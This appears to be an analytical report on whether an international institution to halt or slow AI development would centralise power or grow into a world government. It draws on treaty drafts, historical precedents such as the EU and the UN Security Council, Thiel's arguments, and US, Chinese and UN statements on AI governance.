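If the sixfold trend continued for ten years, the cap would fall to what one H100 can do in about half a minute. Training a powerful AI that quickly seems implausible, so the trend must flatten before then. Inspectors under an ordinary treaty could keep watch for decades if it flattens while a dangerous model still takes a building full of chips, but not if it flattens only once training one costs as little as a used car.

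## Would the institution centralise power or grow beyond its task?

An institution for slowing AI could centralise power in several ways. It could centralise rules, if one body decided how much training everyone in the world may do. It could centralise force, if one body could compel any country to obey. It could also centralise AI itself, if one project ended up with the strongest systems. One kind of control doesn't always bring the others. The Universal Postal Union, for example, sets rules for international mail but has no army. Centralising AI may be an exception, because a project with far stronger AI than everyone else's might use it to gain control of the rules and the force as well.

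### Stopping AI, approving it and building it

In March 2026, Carlsmith used "red-lighting" to mean halting progress and "green-lighting" to mean approving the next step once it is safe enough. He thinks a regulator within one country can do both without becoming dangerously powerful. The Federal Aviation Administration, for example, certifies American airliners but doesn't build them, and the manufacturers still compete. A government that licensed AI this way would gain little new power, since it already regulates other technologies and controls the police and the army.

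Carlsmith sees nobody neutral enough to approve new models when the countries involved are rivals. Suppose an American company has to show that a new model will be safe before it can train it. The reviewers need to see how the company trains its models. If some reviewers are Chinese, or might secretly work for China, the American government will assume that whatever they see reaches Beijing. If China also has a secret project, the leaked information would speed that project up and shorten the time the halt can last.

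Governments could avoid this problem by sharing all their methods, but the leading country would lose its lead and not get it back if the agreement collapsed. They could merge their projects into one international laboratory, which would have the strongest AI in the world. Or one country could become powerful enough to impose limits on the rest without showing them anything. Carlsmith worries most about the single laboratory and the dominant country, even if that country is a democracy.

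A body that only stopped AI would avoid most of this. But Carlsmith thinks planning only for a stop would be a mistake, because researchers have to work on real systems to learn how to make them safe, and he doubts that a total stop could hold for decades. Someone would eventually have to decide who may build what. An institution designed only to stop AI might therefore quickly acquire the power to approve it, leaving little time to design safeguards.

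In the strictest draft, Scher and colleagues suggest that a globally monitored AI project should exist before the halt ends. They leave open who would run it, and whoever did might control the first superintelligence.

| Arrangement | Who makes the rules? | Who has the force? | Who has the strongest AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US–China pact | The two governments together | Each government at home | Companies in both countries |
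| Strictest draft | The United States and China together | Member states | Owners of existing models, until the halt ends |
| Worldwide cap with one international laboratory | An international body | Member states, unless they give the body an army | The laboratory |
| A race that one country wins outright | The winner | The winner | The winner |

Even a body that only made rules would have more power over people's lives if it controlled AI chips than if it controlled uranium. Uranium's main use apart from bombs is generating electricity, so a regulator can track the fuel without knowing what anyone does with the electricity. AI chips run many kinds of programs, and an inspector who wants to rule out forbidden training has to learn something about the owner's other work. An official who could switch chips off remotely could also disable a newspaper or an opposition party that relied on them.

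### The risk of permanent tyranny

Nora Belrose argues that governments probably couldn't establish a global pause that worked, and that if they could, the machinery needed to enforce it would raise the risk of permanent global tyranny too much. Belrose classes such a tyranny, like extinction, as an existential catastrophe.

The argument depends on the tyranny being permanent. Earlier dictatorships ended because foreign armies defeated them, because richer and freer neighbours made them look bad, or because the dictator died and his successors relaxed control. A worldwide dictatorship would have no neighbours, and its opponents would have nowhere to flee. It might also use AI to read everyone's messages and stop opponents from organising. If permanent tyranny is as bad as extinction, a halt that cut the chance of extinction by five percentage points would be worth having only if it raised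 the chance of such a tyranny by less than five, and nobody can reliably estimate either number.

Belrose does not explain how inspections would lead to tyranny, but refers readers to Matthew Barnett. The police state Barnett describes would arise from keeping AI from everyone for decades after it has become cheap. The objection is therefore much weaker against a two-year halt, or against a pact under which two governments monitor only large data centres.

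Scher and colleagues concede that governments could abuse parts of their plan, such as gathering chips into a few places, monitoring training and tracking researchers. They consider the present course far more dangerous. If a private company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, "perhaps 1-10 individuals" would control the most powerful technology in history, and others would have little chance of removing them. A halt would give governments time to set up some oversight first.

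Two of the drafters had earlier been less sure that a halt compared so well with the alternatives. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) rated four possible futures by their risk of "bad lock-in", which includes a stable global dictatorship. They rated the risk as medium both for a halt and for a world where governments leave AI companies largely alone, as they mostly did then. They rated it as high only for a race by the US government to control AI worldwide.

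The two judgements are compatible if light regulation won't last, and Barnett and Scher think it won't. They expect governments to take a much larger part in AI as it becomes important to their armies. So the claim that a halt carries less risk of tyranny depends partly on this forecast.

### The race as a route to a dominant power

An American national project would try to win the race and then control AI development everywhere. Barnett and Scher say it would need to stay ahead of other countries without starting a war, keep control of its own AI, turn its technical lead into a decisive advantage, and prevent its own leaders from using that advantage to seize power.

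People have proposed versions of this to make AI safe. Carlsmith quotes a 2024 essay in which Amodei suggested that a coalition of democracies use AI to gain "robust military superiority" and share the benefits with countries that supported it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, suggested offering China a deal once it was clear that the United States would win. Such a plan could also slow AI, since the winner could forbid everyone else from building dangerous systems. But it would be more centralised than the strictest draft, under which the United States and China can each block the other. Forethought worries that the first project to build human-level AI might become a de facto world government, and that worry applies directly to a plan like this.

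A race might also have no clear winner. Chinese companies have stayed within months of American ones, and if several countries remain that close, none may ever be able to dictate to the rest. Someone who expects that outcome has less reason to accept a powerful institution as the lesser danger, at least if their concern is tyranny.

Carlsmith leaves the overall comparison open. A halt would give societies time to build checks on whoever controls AI, and governments that don't believe in the extinction risk might still join one to stop a rival from gaining military supremacy. But a halt could let authoritarian countries catch up with democratic ones. He points out that extra time helps safety research more reliably than it helps prevent concentrated power, because researchers seldom lose what they have learned, while the political situation can easily get worse during a pause.

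### Spillover and the European Union

In *The Uniting of Europe* (1958), the American political scientist Ernst Haas developed the main theory of how a narrow institution grows. He studied the European Coal and Steel Community, which six countries had founded a few years earlier to put their coal and steel industries under a common authority. Haas expected what he called spillover, in which governments that manage one industry together find that they can't do it well without managing related ones, such as transport and energy. Companies and trade unions start lobbying the common authority instead of their own governments, and its officials look for more to do.

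Much of this happened. The six countries agreed in 1957 to create a common market, and their successors added environmental rules, a shared currency and some control over borders. Governments had to approve every new treaty unanimously, but the community's court also expanded the community's powers through its rulings. In 1964, it held that European law overrides national law, although the treaties did not say so.

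A body that limited AI training would face similar pressures. It would have to restrict research as well as chips, and Scher and colleagues accept that their research limits may have to expand to cover other ways of building AI. They also write that once an AI could do catastrophic harm or automate much of AI research, governments would have to control how people use AI as well as how they train it, which would be more invasive. AI already does much of the work of building AI, so an institution founded now might have to supervise how people use AI from the start. If governments also refused to lift a halt until they had dealt with mass unemployment, the institution's officials would have a reason to take an interest in labour policy.

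Europe also shows where spillover can stop. France proposed a European army, but its own parliament rejected the plan in 1954. In 1965 President de Gaulle withdrew French ministers from the community's meetings for months, partly to resist majority voting. By 1975 Haas himself had called theories of regional integration obsolescent. More than seventy years after the coal and steel treaty, the European Union has many laws but no army of its own, and Britain was able to leave.

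### General laws from the Security Council

The UN Security Council gained new powers without any change to its founding treaty. Until 2001 it had responded to particular crises. That year, Resolution 1373 required every state to make financing terrorism a crime. It named no country and had no end date. In 2004 Resolution 1540 ordered every state to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from private groups and to tighten its border and export controls. Talmon (2005) named this new role in the title of *The Security Council as World Legislature*.

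Lawyers disagree about whether the Council may do this. Musmeci (2023), in *Taking Stock*, quotes Talmon's view that it must be able to deal with abstract threats as well as specific ones, provided its orders have a genuine link to keeping the peace. Musmeci himself thinks the Charter lets the Council act only on specific situations. But he finds that governments widely welcomed and sponsored its later general resolutions on people who travelled abroad to fight for groups such as Islamic State, and he argues that this approval now affects how lawyers should read the Charter. If he is right, an institution can act beyond its powers and later gain the powers it lacked because its members stopped objecting.

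The resolutions also affected domestic law. *Anti-Terrorism Resolutions*, an article critical of the Council, describes how Resolution 1373 shaped the debate over India's anti-terrorism laws. In 2002 India passed an act that let the authorities hold suspects without charge for up to 180 days, a period the Council had not asked for. India repealed the act two years later after complaints of abuse. A government that wanted to watch its programmers more closely could similarly use an AI treaty as an excuse for powers the treaty didn't require.

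But the Council has mostly limited its general laws to terrorism and weapons of mass destruction. After 25 years of making laws for the whole world, it is not much closer to being a world government.

### Bodies that stayed narrow

Many international bodies have hardly grown beyond their original tasks. European governments set up a commission for shipping on the Rhine in 1815, and that is still what it deals with. The International Atomic Energy Agency has gained stronger inspection powers since it was founded in 1957, but it still inspects nuclear material.

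Some global institutions have grown slightly beyond their original task. In 2016 members of the Montreal Protocol agreed to cut a group of refrigerants that do almost no harm to the ozone layer but warm the climate. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons could originally establish that someone had used a chemical weapon, but not who. In 2018 members voted by 82 to 24 to let them name the culprit. Russia objected and has refused to recognise the result, and nobody has forced it to.

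These cases are weaker evidence about a powerful AI institution than their number suggests, because few people have a reason to want more from a commission that manages river traffic. The bodies with real authority, such as the EU institutions and the UN Security Council, grew the most.

The closest precedent for an association of states turning into a government is the United States. In 1787 Congress called a convention in Philadelphia for the "sole and express purpose" of revising the Articles of Confederation, but the delegates wrote a new constitution instead. The Articles required all thirteen states to approve any change, whereas the new constitution took effect among the states that ratified it once nine had done so. Rhode Island, which had refused to send delegates, joined in 1790 after the Senate voted to cut off trade with it. An AI agreement that began as a treaty could in principle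 change in the same way, if enough powerful members wanted it to and could put pressure on the rest. But the United States and China would be much less likely to merge their authority by accident than thirteen states that shared a language and had just fought a war on the same side.

On this record, an AI institution would probably expand its powers over AI, and perhaps over computing and some kinds of research. It would be much less likely to run schools or command armies, because governments have been reluctant to give up those powers even where they gave up many others.

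### Restraint without a ruler

Daniel Deudney, a political scientist at Johns Hopkins University, argues that states can bind one another without putting anyone above them. *The Philadelphian system* (1995), his study of the American union before the Civil War, calls this arrangement "negarchy", to distinguish it from anarchy and hierarchy. The union had no monopoly of legitimate force, so it was not a state in Weber's sense, but its members were not independent countries either. The federal army had only about 16,000 men in 1860, and the states had their own militias. The precedent is also a warning, because the arrangement ended in civil war after eleven states tried to leave.

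Deudney (2024), in *Nuclear One-Worldisms, Planetary Vulnerability and Whole Earth Security*, applies the idea to nuclear weapons. He writes that nearly all the early thinkers who wanted a new world order to control these weapons wanted a world state. They feared it would become a despotism, and none of the checks they designed seemed strong enough to rely on. He proposes restraints without a world state. Countries would dismantle their deployed weapons but keep the means to rebuild them, in similar fortified sites that they all monitored. If one country began rebuilding, the others would have time to respond. Countries could leave the arrangement, and international bodies would ideally have almost no armed force.

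His scheme would still have some of a government's powers. Leaders who broke its rules could be prosecuted personally, in courts open to everyone. In *On Wells, World Government, and Our Possibly Dystopian Space Future*, Deudney (2016) distinguishes a world government from a world state and expects world government to take the form of increasingly strong mutual restraints. Deudney's *Bounding Power* also uses "world government" for an order of that kind.

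Inoguchi (2008), in a review of *Bounding Power*, praised the book but complained that it doesn't explain how the world would reach the order it proposes without a lot of violence or a steep hierarchy, which that order is meant to avoid. He asked how anyone would persuade the nuclear powers to give up their weapons, and whether the United States would go first.

Parts of the idea suit AI well and would not require orders from a world authority. The United States and China could station inspectors in each other's data centres. Carlsmith suggests that countries could build approved data centres where rivals could easily attack them, so that each country would have something to lose if the agreement broke down.

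Other parts are harder to apply to AI. Deudney points out that all the world's bomb material would roughly fill a school gymnasium and gives off radiation that inspectors can detect, whereas a trained model fits on a laptop and gives off no radiation. He would also have countries open their weapons laboratories and share their test results, but publishing AI methods could help a cheat build what the agreement forbids.

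Mutual restraint also requires members strong enough to restrain one another. Under the strictest draft, only the two leaders would be that strong, so they would form a negarchy with each other while the other members sat below them in a hierarchy.

### What the safeguards would cost

Carlsmith suggests dividing oversight among independent bodies, setting an end date for the institution's powers and making it work openly. Scher and colleagues mention shared control among countries, narrow powers and transparency. Most safeguards make a slowdown easier to escape or slower to adapt, so making the institution more trustworthy may also shorten its life.

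*A right to leave* protects members from an institution that turns abusive, and the threat of leaving may keep it from doing so. But it also means that one election could end a halt, if the new government withdraws. The United States left the Paris climate agreement in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in January 2026. The agreement survived because cuts in emissions elsewhere still do some good. A halt on AI might not survive a US departure, because the United States has so many of the world's chips.

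The strictest draft would take the chips of any country that leaves, which protects the halt but removes most of the safeguard that a right to leave provides. A compromise would let the country keep its chips but require inspectors to stay for another year. Other governments would have some warning, and the country would eventually be free of the rules.

*An expiry date* forces governments to decide whether they still want the institution. Suppose an agreement lapses every five years unless both the United States and China renew it, and each has a 90% chance of agreeing each time. The agreement would need five renewals to last 30 years, and the chance of getting all five is 0.81^5, or about 35%. If ten countries had to agree, each with the same odds, the chance would be about 0.5%.

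A known end date also weakens cooperation, because a country that cheats has less future cooperation to lose as the date approaches. Each country would be tempted to stockpile chips and ideas for the day the limits ended. Governments could reduce this risk by deciding several years ahead whether to renew the limits.

An institution's power may not end when its treaty expires. The coal and steel treaty had a 50-year term and ended in 2002, but by then the European Community was ready to take over its work.

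*Splitting powers* would make separate bodies responsible for tracking chips, setting compute limits and authorising punishments, so that nobody could use all three powers against an opponent. Each body would need the others' cooperation, which would slow decisions. If better methods cut the compute needed for a dangerous model sixfold a year, an 18-month argument over a new limit would leave the old one about 15 times too loose. Letting one official tighten the limit temporarily, as the strictest draft allows, would shorten the delay but return some power to one person.

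Separating inspection from rule-making seems fairly easy, because inspectors can report what they find without setting the limit. A separate court could hear complaints from companies and researchers without holding up every inspection.

*Having no armed force* removes the most direct way for an institution's officials to seize power. Every treaty proposal described earlier includes this safeguard, at least by default, since none creates a world army. But enforcement then depends on the members with the strongest armies, which may refuse to act against an ally and will not act against themselves.

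## How is the label used in politics?

Opponents of international AI rules often warn of a world government, though no government has proposed one for AI. Peter Thiel uses the term itself. Trump attacks "globalist" schemes, and his officials object to "global governance", a phrase that Chinese and UN officials use with approval.

### Thiel's one-world state

Thiel co-founded PayPal and Palantir, which sells surveillance and data-analysis software to governments. He argues that fear of catastrophe is the most likely way a world government would come about, and he makes this case through Christian prophecy about the Antichrist, a deceiver who gains power over the world before the end of history. In an October 2024 interview with the Hoover Institution, an American think tank, he said the Antichrist could be a person, a type of person or a system such as communism, and that in each form it aims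 at a one-world state.

Thiel starts with two stories from the early 1900s, by the Russian philosopher Vladimir Solovyov and the English priest Robert Hugh Benson. In both, a charismatic leader takes over the world, but neither writer convincingly explains why everyone submits. Thiel thinks the atomic bomb provided a reason. Once people believed that a technology could kill everybody, they might accept almost any ruler who promised to prevent it. The Antichrist he describes therefore comes to power by talking constantly about Armageddon and offering what the Bible calls "peace and safety".

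Thiel compares the atomic scientists' slogan "One world or none" with the choice "Antichrist or Armageddon". He thinks they describe the same dilemma. In his view, the slogan makes a world state look like the only sane answer, while the religious version makes both options look terrible, so people search for a third.

Thiel's objections to the world state itself are mostly secular. He argues that absolute power would corrupt whoever held it, and that nobody outside could check it. He also expects taxes to rise because nobody could move away, as in "East Germany with no escape". For AI, he borrows Bostrom's argument about policing dangerous technology and concludes that the authorities would have to "monitor every keystroke everywhere". He applies this to stopping AI in general, while Matthew Barnett makes a similar forecast only for a halt that continues after AI has become very cheap.

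He developed the argument in four private lectures in San Francisco in September 2025. According to Reason's *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures*, he said the Antichrist of this century is "a Luddite who wants to stop all science". He also named Bostrom, the climate activist Greta Thunberg, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, as "legionnaires of the Antichrist" who argue for world government.

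That description is imprecise. The treaty published with Yudkowsky's book would cover only AI, Bostrom did not campaign for the policing he described, and Thunberg mostly asks existing governments to cut emissions.

Thiel also applies the idea of a world state more broadly than political scientists do. He listed "tax treaties, financial surveillance, and sanctions architecture" as features of an "Antichrist-like system", and complained that Americans can no longer hide their money. Those are largely powers that one national government holds and others find hard to resist, which makes them hegemony. Thiel partly accepts this, since he called America "ground zero" for both the one-world state and the resistance to it.

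Thiel and a co-author, Sam Wolfe, have since published two essays in First Things, a conservative religious magazine. The first, *Voyages to the End of the World*, traces the theme through fiction, including the comic *Watchmen*, whose villain fakes an alien attack to frighten the Cold War powers into peace. The second is more direct, and its Antichrist is a kindly administrator who creates harmonised regulations in the name of safety, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet*. AI safety researchers could help create a tyranny without wanting one, because a later ruler could take over the treaties and moratoriums they had built.

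This is the most serious part of Thiel's case, and it doesn't depend on theology. An institution can grow beyond what its founders intended, as the European Union and the Security Council have. But the history of nuclear weapons counts against his claim about fear, because eighty years of nuclear fear have produced treaties, inspectors and hotlines, but no world state. Thiel's best reply would be that governments have so far lacked the means to watch everyone, and that AI could provide them.

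Lichtenberg finds the theory suspiciously convenient, though he doesn't call Thiel insincere. He writes that Thiel's Antichrist looks "exactly like the people who want to regulate Peter Thiel". Palantir benefits from light oversight, and Thiel opposed regulation on economic grounds for decades before he gave religious ones. Lichtenberg's main complaint is that the theory ends discussion, because nobody can argue in good faith about the details of a rule with someone who thinks its supporters are serving the Antichrist.

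But a financial motive doesn't make an argument wrong, and the AI executives who ask for regulation have money at stake too. Thiel's business interests also conflict, since a state that monitored every keystroke would need software much like Palantir's. The columnist Ross Douthat has suggested to him that the Antichrist might find the company's software useful.

Thiel has declined to give a formula for resisting the Antichrist, and he doesn't reject every international agreement. He told the Hoover interviewer that countries should send people who don't believe in free trade to negotiate trade treaties, because believers neglect the details. He has been more hostile to AI rules. According to *Peter Thiel says Obama and Pope Leo are exploiting AI fears* (Tuddenham, 2026), he again presented regulation as a step towards "one world government" in lectures in Nashville in September and October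 2026. He accused Barack Obama and Pope Leo XIV of using AI's unpopularity to make themselves popular.

### What the Trump administration rejects

Trump's officials seldom mention world government. Their usual target is "global governance", which scholars use for cooperation without a world state.

At the UN Security Council in September 2025, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI", as quoted in the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. According to the meeting transcript, the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025), he contrasted "bureaucratic management" with the "independence and sovereignty of nations", and claimed that too much regulation encourages centralisation, making it more likely that someone will use AI for "tyranny and conquest". The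 United States also told the General Assembly's disarmament committee that year that efforts to control AI through the UN were "counterproductive".

At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Kratsios said, "We totally reject global governance of AI" (*Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, 2026). His position in 2025 could be read as an objection only to centralised governance. In the next sentence of the 2026 speech, he warned of "bureaucracies and centralized control", as though global governance implied centralised control. He also advised countries against international efforts that are "either purely symbolic or a sacrifice of national self-determination". If those are the only two kinds, no useful AI treaty could satisfy him, because a voluntary code would be symbolic and a binding cap with inspectors would sacrifice self-determination.

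Kratsios's alternative was what the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) calls "real AI sovereignty", which he explained as owning and using the best technology available. He offered to sell countries the American version. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* points out that the administration's export policy aims at worldwide adoption of American standards and governance models as well as American products. The administration therefore objects to common rules from an international body while hoping that other countries will adopt its own, and those countries could reasonably wonder which arrangement would leave them more independent.

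Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, was more open to cooperation in June 2026. Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on 'real-world harms'* reports that he called the White House "highly skeptical of supranational bodies in the business of governance" but saw potential benefits in working with other countries on cyberattacks, deepfakes and threats to physical infrastructure. The administration had not yet decided how far to cooperate.

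At the General Assembly on 22 September 2026, Trump said the United States totally rejected any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026). On the American right, "globalist" is a term of abuse for people who put international bodies ahead of their own country. Roytburg (2026), in *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*, adds that Trump grouped AI safety advocates with people who had warned about global warming.

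The next day Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the Security Council for much less than a world authority. Amodei wanted narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Altman wanted common standards for measuring what AI systems can do.

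Kratsios rejected even this. Borenstein and Peltz (2026), in *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*, quote him as saying that worries about control of AI were "not a reason to pause its further development" or to build new global structures. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) also quotes him as saying that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". This is a diplomatic form of the causal claim, in which even talks are dangerous because of what they might become. His alternative, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *ABD'li yetkili, "süper yapay zekaya" yönelik küresel kontrol mekanizmasına karşı olduklarını belirtti*, was that Americans' representatives would make laws for Americans, and other countries should do the same for their own people.

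Calling a slowdown institution "global governance" instead of "world government" would therefore gain its supporters very little with this administration, because "global governance" is the phrase Kratsios rejects. "Treaty" or "deal" might be received better. Helberg was open to coordination between governments, and the Center on International Cooperation lists a narrow American deal with China on AI incidents among the same week's developments. But Kratsios also objected to a pause, so he would still have reason to oppose a pact between two governments that required one, even if it created no global structure.

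The American government has not always shared his view. In March 2024 the United States proposed a General Assembly resolution on AI that more than 100 countries co-sponsored. Harris (2024), in *Statement from Vice President Harris on the UN General Assembly Resolution*, welcomed it, saying that technology with global impact "requires global action". The resolution set out principles and was not binding, so her statement shows a friendlier attitude to the language of global action, but not that the Biden administration would have let foreign inspectors into American data centres.

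### What other governments mean by global governance

UN officials deny that they want control over AI. In September 2025, NBC News' *U.S. rejects international AI oversight at U.N. General Assembly* quoted Amandeep Gill, the UN's technology envoy, replying to Kratsios that the UN's efforts were "not top-down power grabs" and that regulation would stay in "sovereign jurisdictions".

Gill was right about the two bodies the UN had just created, because neither can order a government or a company to do anything. One is a panel of scientists who assess the evidence on AI. The other is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva in July 2026. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* describes it as the first international AI forum to include all 193 UN members. But Gill's answer would not work for the strictest draft treaty, because under that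 draft every country except two would lose sovereign control of regulation.

China uses the term "global governance" approvingly. In the 2025 Security Council debate, its vice foreign minister, Ma Zhaoxu, said that China supported "the UN in playing a central role in global AI governance". A year later, the Chinese ambassador, Fu Cong, called for the UN to be the main channel and for developing countries to have more say, according to Xinhua's *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类* (2026). Fu also invited countries to join the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, which he called the first intergovernmental organisation for AI.

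Fu wanted a framework based on broad consensus, which would let China block what it disliked. He did not ask for a cap on training or for inspectors. He also defended each country's right to choose its own AI products and criticised exclusive "small circles" that force others to pick sides, a complaint that fits American export controls. Fu used "global governance" to mean protecting national choices and widening access to technology.

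So China's support for the phrase is weak evidence that it would accept a slowdown institution. Roytburg reports that when leaders of more than 20 mostly European countries called for binding safety measures before the 2026 General Assembly, neither the United States nor China backed them. Gold (2026), in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, argues that Trump's position contrasts even with Xi Jinping's, which is fair as a description of tone.

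Russia's position is closer to the American one than might be expected from a rival. *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026) reports that Russia's deputy ambassador wanted each state to decide on its own controls, and wanted international dialogue to be held only between governments and by consensus. In 2025 the Russian delegate had also doubted that AI in general was a matter for the Security Council, and complained that Western countries held too many of its seats.

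European governments ask for more global regulation of AI. France's foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, urged countries to write common rules within the UN, strengthen oversight and set up a global mechanism for governing AI. His British counterpart, Ed Miliband, wanted a single set of global standards. Neither proposed taking control of armies, taxes or general lawmaking away from states.

Some poorer countries see international rules as a defence of their sovereignty. Sierra Leone's foreign minister told the Council in 2025 that the world needed a governance framework because a few countries and companies would otherwise wield "immense power over the rest of the world". Pakistan's defence minister said AI must not become "a tool of coercion or technological monopoly". The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio warned the same meeting against ceding "national sovereignty to companies or the models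 they deploy". Like Thiel, they fear a power that nobody can escape, but they expect it to come from whoever leads in AI.

These arguments now reach a large audience. The Center on International Cooperation notes that AI came up in 128 of the 194 speeches at the 2026 General Assembly, up from five in 2022.

### Do the words change what people support?

Surveys suggest that people care a good deal about what a world government would do. In *Who on Earth Wants a World Government, What Kind, and Why?* (2024), Farsan Ghassim and Markus Pauli ran a survey experiment in 17 countries. They randomly assigned each person a description of a world government. Some descriptions gave no details, while others said that it would be democratic or would handle only global issues such as climate change. Because the assignment was random, differences in the answers must come from the descriptions.

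Support for a world government rose when it was described as democratic and limited to global issues. Such a government had majority support nearly everywhere except in the United States. That is a problem for anyone hoping to build a slowdown institution called a world government, because many of the leading AI companies are American.

The experiment kept the words "world government" and varied the powers that government would have, so it doesn't show how much the name itself reduces support. Participants also hadn't just been through a campaign against the idea. A real proposal would face months of speeches about globalist schemes, and support for something unfamiliar can fall quickly once opponents start to describe it.

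In a 1946 Gallup poll, 54% of Americans wanted to turn the UN into a world government with power over all nations' armed forces, including their own, and 24% were against. By 2013 the phrase "world government" had sinister associations for many voters. Public Policy Polling found that 28% of voters believed a secretive elite with a globalist agenda was plotting to rule through an authoritarian world government.

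In *A Dirty Word or a Dirty World?* (2010), the psychologists David Hardisty, Eric Johnson and Elke Weber tested whether changing only the name of a climate policy affects support for it. They offered people a choice between products such as airline tickets, where the more expensive one included a charge to fund cuts in carbon emissions. Some people read that the charge was a carbon offset, and others that it was a carbon tax. Republicans were much less willing to pay the charge when it was called a tax, while the name made little difference to Democrats.

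The label "world government" may well have a similar effect. In 2017 a survey for the Global Challenges Foundation, a Swedish organisation, asked people in eight countries about a new supranational organisation that could make enforceable decisions on global risks. About seven in ten were in favour. The survey did not also present the proposal under a more alarming name, so its results don't show whether the label would reduce support.

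The closest evidence on AI is polling about a pause, not about the body that would enforce it. In 2023 the pollster YouGov asked Americans about pausing some AI research, using several wordings, and found between 58% and 61% in support. The research group Rethink Priorities asked its own version of the question and found 51% in favour and 25% against. Wording therefore seems to matter somewhat, though less than one might expect for such an unfamiliar subject.

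Researchers could test the label's effect directly by describing the same AI treaty to everyone, with the same inspectors and right to leave, but calling it a treaty for some people, global governance for others and world government for the rest. If the carbon experiment is a guide, the label would matter most to people whose politicians had already taught them to dislike it.

### People who defend the idea openly

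Some supporters defend the unpopular words rather than avoid them. The Swedish philosopher Torbjörn Tännsjö gave his 2008 book *Global Democracy* the subtitle *The Case for a World Government*, and argued that states should hand their sovereignty to an elected world parliament. World federalists still campaign for something similar. On AI, Nonzero's *Trump's Dangerous AI Nationalism* defends the milder phrase that Kratsios rejects. It welcomes the UN's scientific panel and Global Dialogue as a small step, but says effective global AI governance could hardly be "any further away from reality than it is".

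Pope Benedict XVI is an awkward case for Thiel, whose second First Things essay draws on Benedict's writing about the end of the world. In *Caritas in Veritate* (2009), Benedict wrote that there was "urgent need of a true world political authority" to deal with disarmament, the environment and the world economy. He avoided the word "government" but wanted this authority to have effective power, within limits set by law. It would also respect subsidiarity, the principle that the smallest body able to solve a problem should handle it.

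Thiel's interviewer at Hoover put a similar idea to him and attributed it to the Harvard law professor Adrian Vermeule. Thiel didn't object to subsidiarity itself, but he argued that once people treat nuclear weapons or climate change as an absolute emergency, the decisions have to move to the very top, and nobody leaves them to the city of Palo Alto.
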